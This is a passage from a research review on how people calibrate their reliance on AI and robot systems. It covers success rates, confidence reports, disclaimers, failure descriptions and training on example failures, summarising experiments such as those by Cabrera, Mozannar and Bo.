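| Put a tomato can in the fridge | 9 of 10 |

Any record with the same bottle, door or movement would suggest to an owner that the robot could put the tea away. The failure comes from some combination of the three that the task descriptions don't reveal. The related failure case would not have helped much either, because it would have led the owner to watch for a frozen arm. The robot grasped the soup can and then stopped, which an onlooker would call a lapse, whereas with the tea it made a mistake by trying to pick up the wrong object.

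A small change to a single task can matter just as much. In *OpenVLA*, the robot scored 8 out of 10 for putting a carrot on a plate, but 4.5 when the plate was higher than usual, with half a point for partial successes. The 40% that Sheidlower and colleagues gave for this task appears to come from the raised plate, which their description didn't mention. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of tests for such robot models, the success rates of two well-known models fell to zero once an object was more than a short distance from its place in the training demonstrations, because the arm still reached for the old position. In another test, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. An owner would naturally take the separate successes as good evidence that the robot could do both in a row.

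Researchers have tried to measure task similarity automatically. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, started from the idea that a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. They trained a small neural network to predict how a robot would do on each task from its results on others, and varied how the network represented the tasks:

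1. As random numbers, so that no task resembled any other.
2. As a numerical summary of the task's written description.
3. As a similar summary that gave most of the weight to the verbs. Ordinary summaries depended too much on the nouns, so that two different actions with the same object looked more alike than the same action with two objects.
4. As numbers fitted in advance to all the results. This isn't possible for a new task, but it gives an upper limit.

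Written descriptions generally beat random numbers, and emphasising the verbs helped further, but neither reached the upper limit. Descriptions helped most in a set of evaluations where many tasks differed only in the object, such as picking up milk or shrimp. They helped much less with the tasks from *OpenVLA*, where even the fitted numbers had only a small advantage. Anwar and colleagues suspect that part of the missing information is in the robot's first view of the scene, which their method ignored. This would fit the examples of the raised plate and the displaced objects. It also suggests that a label such as "similar task" needs evidence that success at one task goes with success at the other. Participants in the household-robot study received no such evidence.

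### Estimates that were always right

Sheidlower and colleagues presented the published success rate for the requested task as the robot's estimate, using the words "The robot estimates it can successfully complete the task", although none of the robots estimated anything. They also used that rate as the probability that each video would show a success, so the estimates were exactly right within the experiment.

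The "estimates" and the "real data" were both published results, but the estimates were for the task participants had asked about and the real data was for a different task. Participants who distrusted the estimates and preferred the real data were therefore discounting the better figure. For the soup can, they would have relied on the tea bottle's success rate of 20% instead of the can's own 80%. The experiment supports the conclusion that an accurate success rate for the requested task helps people predict the outcome. It doesn't test whether a robot's own estimate helps, because a real estimate can be wrong, sometimes badly.

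Two other experiments did test inaccurate estimates. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people were asked to identify cities from photographs. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

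| Average stated confidence | Adopted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

People therefore lost a good part of the benefit when the AI's average confidence was off by ten points. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the error. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised the problem. But they also came to distrust the AI's answers, rejected more good advice, and did no better overall.

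The other experiment is closer to the household robots. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could drive it themselves or let it drive. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants this rating was based on 100 simulated runs of the route, and for others the researchers picked it at random.

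People lost the robot in a crater less often when they had reports based on simulations than when they had no report. Part of that improvement may reflect caution, since people also called off more missions when they had a report. They drove more themselves when the robot reported low confidence. They tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate, so even random reports could influence their decisions. Their trust ratings hardly differed between simulation-based reports and no report.

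Honestly reported success rates can also mislead when they are based on only a few trials. A robot that succeeds in four of five trials has an observed rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 28% to 99%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates that it takes about 356 trials of each robot to reliably tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. Most of the rates in the household-robot study came from five or ten trials. *OpenVLA* reports two sets of ten trials for some tasks, with considerably different results. The robot took grapes out of a pot four times in one set and eight times in the other, and put an eggplant in a pot ten times and then seven.

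The small number of trials behind each success rate didn't affect the experiment, because the researchers used the published rates to choose the videos. It would matter to an owner, whose robot might succeed only half the time at a task with a reported 80% success rate. Participants saw the number of trials, as in "4/5 times, or 80%", but the study didn't examine whether they gave less weight to a rate from five trials than to one from ten.

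### What the prediction score left out

Counting "neutral" as a prediction of failure could also exaggerate how much people learned from the numbers they saw. A person who has no information about a task has good reason to answer "neutral", but because the robots succeeded about two thirds of the time, that answer would be scored as wrong about two thirds of the time. If seeing any reasonable number then led the person to agree that the robot would succeed, their measured accuracy would rise even if they had learned nothing about which tasks were likely to fail. In signal detection terms, their criterion would have shifted while their sensitivity stayed the same.

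An improvement of this kind could be large. Someone who agreed on a random 87% of the tasks would also have been right 61.9% of the time on average. Participants probably did get somewhat better at telling the robot's successes from its failures, because their comfort and trust rose with the success rates they saw. To show how much better, the researchers would need to report the share of failures people predicted and the share of successes they wrongly doubted, with and without each type of information.

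The more serious limitation for failure cases is that the study scored participants only on predicting whether the robot would succeed. Someone who read that the robot might drop the Coke can on the counter could have cleared the counter or stood ready to catch the can, but the study could not measure that benefit. Failure cases also gave participants little information about the chance of success, because 15 of the 16 tasks, all except wiping the board, had one available.

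Failure cases also had little chance to work as theory suggests they should. An owner who learns that a robot drops transparent objects can apply that lesson to many later tasks. In this study, however, the tasks came from three robot models with different weaknesses, and each failure case described one task, so there was no single error boundary for even a careful participant to learn.

A fairer test would ask people to choose the most likely failure from a list, or to pick a precaution and then see if it worked. It could also credit them for knowing how far a robot is likely to get through a task. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the robot model π0.5 completed only 13.5% of complex tasks but reached nearly half of the intermediate steps. An owner who knew only the success rate might conclude that the robot isn't worth using, but one who also knew how far it usually gets could,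 for example, let it fetch and open a jar and then do the pouring themselves.

Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report both the most common and the worst failure cases, based on what participants said they wanted. Most participants rated failure cases as useful and felt better informed with them, and many asked for more detail about what could go wrong, how bad it could be and whether the robot could recover. These are good reasons to publish the information, which takes little effort to record during an evaluation. But the study provides no evidence that failure cases helped anyone anticipate a failure, and the results for related-task success rates show that people can value information that misleads them. It would also help if developers reported how often each failure happens, since a description alone doesn't show this.

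## Experiments with written warnings and descriptions of failures

A written statement about an AI's errors can be as general as one accuracy figure or as specific as a note that the AI confuses two species of woodpecker. In experiments, general statements mostly changed how much people relied on an AI. Specific statements sometimes also helped people judge when to rely on it, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one fairly small study.

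### Overall accuracy figures

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people respond to a stated accuracy figure before and after they have used the system. Participants guessed whether someone at a speed dating event would want to see their date again. They then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 events, they saw how accurate they and the model had been so far, but they never found out whether any particular prediction was right.

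In the first experiment, some of the 1,994 participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, and 80% of those in the first half were right. When the model disagreed with their first guess, people who had read 90% or 95% generally switched to its answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback screen and 1.4% after it, so its effect was smaller but still present once people had experience with the model.

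The stated accuracy could help participants decide how much to rely on the model overall, but it couldn't show them which predictions were wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that they decided partly by comparing the model's score with their own. They tended to trust the model more after the feedback if it had outscored them, unless it had scored far below its stated accuracy.

Two further experiments varied the model's record on the first 20 events.

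| Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on first 20 events | Did the stated figure still affect reliance afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| 757 (in two groups) | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectably |
| | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every level |

The second experiment gives some evidence of the success-failure asymmetry. People who read "90%" and then saw a record of 55% relied on the model about as much as people who had read "60%". They had good reason to disregard the stated figure, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 events right only about once in 17,000 tries. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right even more rarely, about once in 27,000 tries. Yet people who read "60%" and then saw a perfect record still switched less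 than people who had read "90%". A poor record seems to have overridden a high stated figure more fully than a perfect record overrode a low one. The third experiment makes this less certain because, with a wider gap between the stated figures, they still mattered after a record of 55%.

Giving people any accuracy figure may also raise their trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with a machine's help. Participants trusted the machine more when they were told its accuracy, even if the stated figure was 50%, no better than chance. The effect of the 50% statement almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

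Not every experiment found this boost. In the speed dating experiment, people who read no accuracy figure relied on the model about as much as those who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the hotel reviews again and found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

Many people would also struggle to relate a test score to their own tasks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a language model's score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, would mean to an everyday user. It suggests plain reports of how a model is likely to behave.

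### Disclaimers and short lessons

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found that a disclaimer under every answer worked better than one would expect in one of two tasks. Such a disclaimer can't show which answers are wrong, so one would expect it to make people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and asked each of them to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and chose between them at random, so the model's age matters little here.

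A quarter of the participants saw the plain advice. Another quarter saw advice that always ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The sensitivity values are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper.

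| Advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| With answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting the uncertain words mainly made people reject more advice, both correct and wrong. With the disclaimer, over-reliance fell and there was no sign that under-reliance rose. The ratio of correct advice accepted to wrong advice accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

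The improvement might have come from participants checking the advice more carefully. People can check an LSAT argument by rereading it, but they can't count the hidden beans in a photograph. On the jars, the disclaimer had the effect one would expect if it made people more cautious in general. They followed bad advice 53% of the time instead of 61%, and good advice 74% of the time instead of 80%, counting advice as followed if they moved more than halfway towards it. Neither change was significant. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, which doesn't fit the idea that they checked it more carefully.

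The LSAT result could also be due to chance. It rests on about 170 answers per group to two questions, and its *p*-value was 0.04. The researchers compared this ratio between an intervention and the plain advice 12 times, including three ways of scoring the jars, and only this comparison was significant. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers. Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Each participant saw the disclaimer four times, while a regular chatbot user might see one thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

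Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer was in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or missing. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when it was missing. The differences between placements were not significant.

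Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can backfire, because some participants took them as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. One person wrote that this increased their confidence in the information. This effect is plausible and would matter if it were common, but we can't tell from comments like this how often it happens or whether it outweighs the caution that a disclaimer produces in others.

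Cues that appear in some answers but not others, such as contradictions, are more likely to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment on features of language models' answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

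Short lessons could teach people to look for such cues. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper argues that such lessons should teach pupils to question and regulate their use of a model, not only how it works, and recommends measuring behaviour as well as self-reports. The pair of counts that Bo and colleagues used would be the most informative measure of reliance, because a lesson that only made pupils suspicious would raise both counts.

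### Reasons for errors

An explanation of why a system makes mistakes is more specific than a disclaimer, but it can increase unwarranted reliance. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which university students decided whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased students' trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

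A likely reason is that the explanation made an alarming error understandable. This helps if people would otherwise abandon a good system after a single mistake. But a bad system's errors can also have understandable causes, so this kind of explanation will make people more forgiving of bad systems too.

Explaining why an AI or robot failed helps people anticipate errors only if they can see the cause beforehand, such as dim light. An owner who learns that their robot dropped a vase because a motor sensor occasionally misreads its position knows why the accident happened but can't tell when it will happen again.

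Even telling users about a visible cause of failure can mislead them if it explains only some of the failures. Suppose the robot fails at all ten tasks that involve wet objects and, for other reasons, at ten of the 90 that involve dry ones. An owner who knows about the wet objects can anticipate half of the failures without any false alarms. But if they conclude that the robot is safe with anything dry, they will leave it unsupervised for tasks at which it fails 11% of the time. An explanation that gives one cause of past errors therefore needs to include the failure rate when that cause is absent.

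### Descriptions of where an AI fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions that state where an AI fails and how often, but not why. They recruited 225 people online and assigned each to one of three classification tasks. On each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer, and the rest saw the AI's answer with behaviour descriptions.

Each person classified 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one group where it was weak and one of five from another. Everyone who had the AI's help read beforehand that it was 90% accurate. Those given descriptions of its failures also saw a statement next to every item from these two groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

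| Task | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 20% of the time | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher |
| Naming the scene in a satellite image | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Naming the species of a bird | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Higher |

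The descriptions marked 10 of the 30 items, including seven of the AI's eight errors. Someone who treated every marked item as a likely error would have missed only one error and raised only three false alarms.

Participants given the descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher on the hotel reviews, and about 8 points higher on the birds, than people working without the AI. The birds were the only task on which they did better than both the AI and people working without it. But the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with showing participants only the AI's answers.

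The benefit of descriptions was more consistent on the unmarked items than on the marked ones, where Cabrera and colleagues had expected most of it. People with descriptions did significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answers in just one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. On the ordinary hotel reviews, the AI alone improved people's accuracy by about 13 or 14 points over working without it, while the AI with descriptions improved it by about 20. The researchers conclude that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI where it was strong. The averages fit this conclusion, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two groups with AI on the unmarked items.

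### Why specific warnings need not reduce trust

A warning about one group of cases can also reassure people about the rest. If a system succeeds on a share *a* of all tasks, and the groups it warns about make up a share *s* of tasks with a success rate of *w*, its success rate on everything else is

(*a* − *s w*) / (1 − *s*)

For the robot that struggles with transparent objects, this comes to about 98%, compared with 90% overall. An owner who learns of this weakness should trust the robot much less with glasses and slightly more with towels. In the experiment, the AI was 73% accurate overall and 95% accurate on the unmarked items, so participants had good reason to rely on it when no description appeared.

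This may be why the descriptions did not change ratings of trust and helpfulness. Participants rated the AI as a whole, so if they trusted it less on woodpeckers and more on other birds, the two changes could have cancelled out. The researchers had predicted that trust would rise, and they suggest that the AI seemed more reliable once its errors fell into predictable groups. More simply, the study may have been too small to detect a modest change, especially as nearly everyone already viewed the AI favourably.

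A description of where the AI fails, unlike a general disclaimer, tells people which cases need caution. They can then be more careful in those cases and less careful in others, so their overall level of trust need not change.

Reassurance of this kind is only justified if the warnings cover most of the serious failures. They did in the experiment, because the researchers had placed just one error among the 20 unmarked items. But a real developer may never have tested some kinds of task. If a robot's documentation warns only about transparent objects, an owner could reasonably assume the robot can handle a lit candle, when nobody has tested it. A list of known failures would be safer if the developer also stated what the tests covered and how often the system failed outside the listed cases.

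### When a description helps

A description of an AI's failures can help people only if they recognise the cases it covers, know a better answer than the AI's, and would otherwise have missed the error. The three tasks show how much these conditions matter.

The woodpecker task met all of these conditions. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions of its failures classified the birds less accurately than people working alone. Adding the descriptions significantly improved accuracy. Their wording probably helped, because the descriptions for birds and satellite images named the two classes that the AI confused. A participant who read that the AI mixes up red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers knew that its answer was doubtful and what the right answer probably was.

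On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time without any help. They noticed the AI's errors without prompting, so the descriptions added little.

Participants had the opposite problem with the hotel reviews, where they were right 56% of the time working alone, barely better than guessing. A warning that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them judge the review themselves, and Cabrera and colleagues think they were unsure whether to override the AI.

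Participants could still have used these descriptions without knowing anything about hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on unmarked reviews and reversed it on marked ones would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The participants with descriptions averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI. A low accuracy figure evidently doesn't prompt most people to reverse the AI's answer. A description such as "When the AI calls a very short review genuine, it is usually fake" might have been easier to act on, if the AI's errors did follow that pattern.

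Cabrera and colleagues drew on earlier research for three principles of a good description. It should be actionable, helping people decide both whether to override the AI and what to do instead. The hotel reviews suggest that advice on what to do instead is easy to neglect. A description should also be simple enough to understand and remember, which fits the finding by Bansal and colleagues that people learn simple error boundaries more easily. Finally, it should be significant, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people may start to ignore alerts if they see too many.

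Developers can sometimes fix a failure once they can describe it, but fixing one problem in a machine learning model can cause others, and the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. Describing the failure to users can protect them in the meantime. Developers need to update the description when the model changes, because a user who keeps overriding an AI on woodpeckers after an update has fixed the problem will reject good answers.

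### How far the results carry over

The AI in this experiment was simulated. The researchers chose its answers in advance so that everyone would see the same number of errors of each kind. This made the comparison between groups fair, but it also made the AI's weaknesses unusually clear-cut. Participants had read that the AI was 90% accurate, which was inconsistent with the answers they saw. An AI that is right on only 30% of a third of the items would have to be right on 120% of the others to average 90%. Some participants may have noticed the inconsistency, although the stated accuracy was the same with and without descriptions.

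Each combination of task and condition began with only 25 people, and the researchers excluded 16 of the 225 for failing an attention check or scoring very low. With so few people, each seeing only five items from each weak group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit on one of those groups. The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the subject and nothing to lose from a mistake. An ornithologist might notice the AI's errors without help, and a radiologist might react much more strongly to a warning about a missed tumour.

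On the hotel reviews, participants also needed time to make use of the descriptions. Those who had them began at about the same accuracy as people who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by roughly 0.6 percentage points per item, or about 18 points over the session. On the satellite images, people with descriptions started ahead but had lost their advantage by the end. These exploratory analyses suggest that an experiment with a single warning and a single decision could miss much of the effect.

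People can sometimes work out the weak groups for themselves. One participant who saw the AI's bird classifications without any descriptions noticed that it usually got the general type of bird right but could get the species wrong. That rule covers the wrens and the woodpeckers, and it would also apply to similar birds that the descriptions didn't mention. A developer who knows of such a pattern could state the general rule along with the examples.

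The most important difference from ordinary use is that each description appeared next to the item it concerned, so participants didn't have to remember a warning or decide whether it applied. A chatbot or photo app could often show descriptions this way if its software can detect the relevant group, as it easily could with short reviews. The owner of a home robot would usually have to remember the warning and recognise when it applies. Knowing that a robot drops transparent objects helps only if the owner thinks of it when asking for a glass vase and realises that it also applies to a clear plastic box.

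## Experiments that train people on example failures

People can also learn how an AI fails by practising on examples. They predict how well it will do, or attempt the task with its help, and then find out what it got right. A few dozen examples can make people noticeably better at anticipating failures, but many draw the wrong lesson unless someone tells them what the failures have in common.

### Practice with feedback

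Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested the simplest kind of training, in which people see many examples and learn the outcome of each. Their AI answered questions about pictures and had some odd tendencies. It might name the main colour of the whole picture when asked for the colour of a small object, and it often answered "2" when asked how many of something there were.

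The researchers first asked 88 people with no experience of this AI to predict whether it would answer various questions correctly. These people expected it to succeed about 75% of the time, but it succeeded about 62% of the time. Their predictions were right 60% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. They were often optimistic about counting questions, which AIs of this kind handled badly.

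In the training experiment, each person saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different pictures. Some participants predicted whether the AI would be right, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000. During the first 50 pictures, some people received feedback after every prediction. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| What people predicted | Score from a simple rule | Without feedback | With feedback |
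|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI would be right | 58% (always predict success) | 63% | 76% |
| The AI's exact answer | 31% (its most common answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

Feedback may have raised the first score partly by showing people how often the AI succeeded. If the AI nearly always got a particular question right, people would notice after a few pictures and could then predict success every time. The researchers don't report how well always predicting success would have worked for each question.

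The exact answers are better evidence that people learned when the AI would fail. People who received feedback did 20 percentage points better than they would have by always giving the AI's most common answer to their question, so they must have learned how its answers changed with the picture. For example, they realised that it guessed the number of people from the general layout of the scene instead of counting carefully. Each person practised and was tested on a single question, though, so the experiment doesn't show that they could predict the AI's answers to other questions.

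### Explanations and grouped examples

Some participants also saw information about how the AI had reached its answer, either a chart of its confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves, or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, also tried giving people these explanations without any feedback, or only during practice. People with an explanation never predicted significantly better than people with the same feedback but no explanation.

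The study had about 14 people for each kind of explanation and prediction task, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. But the confidence chart contained little useful information. A neural network that used the same five confidence figures predicted the AI's failures correctly only 61% of the time. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

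Grouping similar examples also failed to help. In one version of the training, people saw between 4 and 16 pictures at once, all of which the AI had given the same answer for, and guessed that answer. They were right 69% of the time during practice, compared with 49% for people who saw one picture at a time. On the test, which showed everyone single pictures, they scored 42%, while the others scored 51%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that people who looked for what a group had in common paid less attention to the details of each picture. A developer who shows home users a gallery of a robot's failures could run into the same problem, because users will have to judge one task at a time.

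### Choosing which examples to show

Fifty random pictures may be enough to learn how an AI handles one question, but a system with many uses calls for a more careful choice. Mozannar and colleagues used their nearest-neighbour model of how people generalise from examples to make that choice. Their method works as follows:

1. For each case in a set with known answers, work out whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right.
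2. Estimate which cases the person would hand to the AI without training, and how many errors would result.
3. Consider every possible example, and every range of similar cases to which the person might apply its lesson. Add the combination that would prevent the most errors.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until there are enough examples.

The method can require that every case within a lesson's range has the same correct decision. If people then apply each lesson to exactly that range, the chosen examples prevent at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the errors that the best possible set of the same size would prevent.

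Showing people a failure is therefore useful only if it would change what they do. An owner who already keeps the robot away from wine glasses gains nothing by watching it drop one. Showing a success can also be useful if people would otherwise refuse the AI's help on tasks it does well.

To test the method, the researchers asked people questions about Wikipedia passages. People could either answer a question or press a button to let the AI answer it, without seeing its answer first. The training consisted of nine examples, each with four stages:

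1. The person answered the question or handed it to the AI.
2. They saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two choices would have been better.
3. They saw two contrasting cases that marked the limits of the lesson, along with ten words typical of the cases it covered.
4. They wrote down a rule for when to use the AI.

They then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own rules still on the screen. The researchers had first examined a real AI but found only a few small groups of questions on which it was weak, so they simulated one that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The right lesson always named a topic, as in "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants."

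Of the 50 people, 25 wrote the right lessons, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. After one example about films, a participant concluded that the AI was bad at "comparing media release dates". That would be a sensible guess about a real AI, but in this experiment the AI's errors depended only on the topic.

Another 50 people trained on 18 examples chosen by LIME, an existing method that highlights the words that most influence an AI's answer. They saw no contrasting cases. Only 14 of the 50 wrote the right lessons. The new training was significantly better, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of examples and how much from the contrasting cases.

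### Whether the right lesson helped

A third group of 50 had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Group | Average score | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong |
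|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, wrote the right lessons | 62.8 | 61% | 47% |
| Trained, wrote the wrong lessons | 53.5 | 63% | 55% |
| No training, saw the AI's answer | 57.6 | 61% | 39% |

People who wrote the right lessons did better than those who wrote the wrong ones, but the training may not have caused the difference. The trained people averaged 58.2 overall, almost the same as the untrained group. The training may have helped half of them and harmed the other half, or it may have had little effect and the people who wrote the right lessons were more careful readers. Much of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves, on which they scored 74, compared with 61 for people who wrote the wrong lessons. The untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the comparison may understate the training's effect.

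Even people who knew the rule often failed to apply it. They handed the AI almost half of the questions it got wrong, although the training had covered nine of the 11 topics and they had their notes in front of them. Their signal-detection sensitivity (*d′*) was only about 0.4, compared with 0.2 for people with the wrong lessons.

### Using software to find and describe failures

Many people had written the wrong lesson, so the next version of the training gave people the correct one. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed software that looks for groups of cases in which people tend to make the wrong choice about using an AI, then describes each group in words.

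The main task was to judge whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first recorded how well 25 people did on their own and when they chose to use the AI's answer. The software then represented each photo as a point, with similar photos close together, and searched for regions where a different choice about using the AI's answer would have improved people's accuracy. Each region had to contain enough photos to be worth teaching, and the same choice had to be best for most of them.

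To describe a region, a language model (GPT-3.5, for example) compared 15 captions of photos inside the region with five captions of photos outside it. For one region, its first description was roughly "highways at night in any weather". The software then found the photo outside the region that best matched this description and the photo inside that matched it worst. The outside photo showed a city street full of cars at night. The language model tried again with both photos' captions added, and after another round its description was limited to highways without heavy traffic.

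During training, people judged a photo from each region and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the region, advice on whether to use the AI there, the accuracy of people and the AI, and a gallery of similar photos. At the end, they repeated any examples they got wrong.

The researchers also ran the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which GPT-3.5 answered and explained. In both tasks, some people saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each item. Each condition had about 50 participants.

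| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, training and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, training made people 5.4 percentage points more accurate (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). This was the only significant improvement over using the AI without training. On the exam questions, training had no detectable effect.

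People who saw recommendations without training did about five points worse on the exam questions and took six seconds longer on each one. The difference could be due to chance, since it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.10). On the traffic lights, people with the same kind of recommendations did slightly but not significantly better than people without them. Among trained people, recommendations raised the share of traffic light photos for which they said they used the AI's answer from 26% to 67%, but did not improve accuracy.

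### Why training helped with only one task

People and the AI were about equally accurate on the traffic lights, so people could gain a lot by learning when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so accepting its answer was usually best. Someone who recognised a likely error often wouldn't have known the right answer. People judging hotel reviews in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues had the same problem.

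Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote in its explanations that a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. People could take this as a warning without any training.

Another likely reason is that even the untrained groups had read a card about the AI's accuracy. For the exam questions, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 86% on psychology and sociology but only 42% on global facts, which people could use immediately. For the traffic lights, it listed 62% on photos with one to four lights and 86% on photos with none. These figures were much harder to use, since people didn't yet know whether a photo contained a light. Training therefore had less to add for the exam questions.

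Even on the traffic lights, people may not have learned the intended rules. One description they read was "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit almost any photo of a road. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different region-finding method, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%. That is not significantly better than no training, but it is too close to the 82.6% scored with descriptions to show that the descriptions mattered. Much of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

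### Training people on language models

Task accuracy can also fail to show what people have learned, because someone may expect the AI to be wrong and still use its answer for lack of a better one. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) repeated the exam-question training with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Before and after the training, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After training, their choices matched the AI's successes and failures better in 18 of the 20 cases, a large and significant improvement.

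This suggests people had learned something the earlier experiment couldn't detect. But everyone judged the same questions twice, and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from judging the questions a second time.

The training also made some predictions worse. Prediction accuracy rose on ten subjects, nearly all of them named in the lessons, and fell on four. It dropped from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, although these were among the AI's weakest subjects. People had apparently applied lessons meant for other subjects. Each figure is based on very few questions, but the drops are a reason to check how training affects the cases it doesn't cover.

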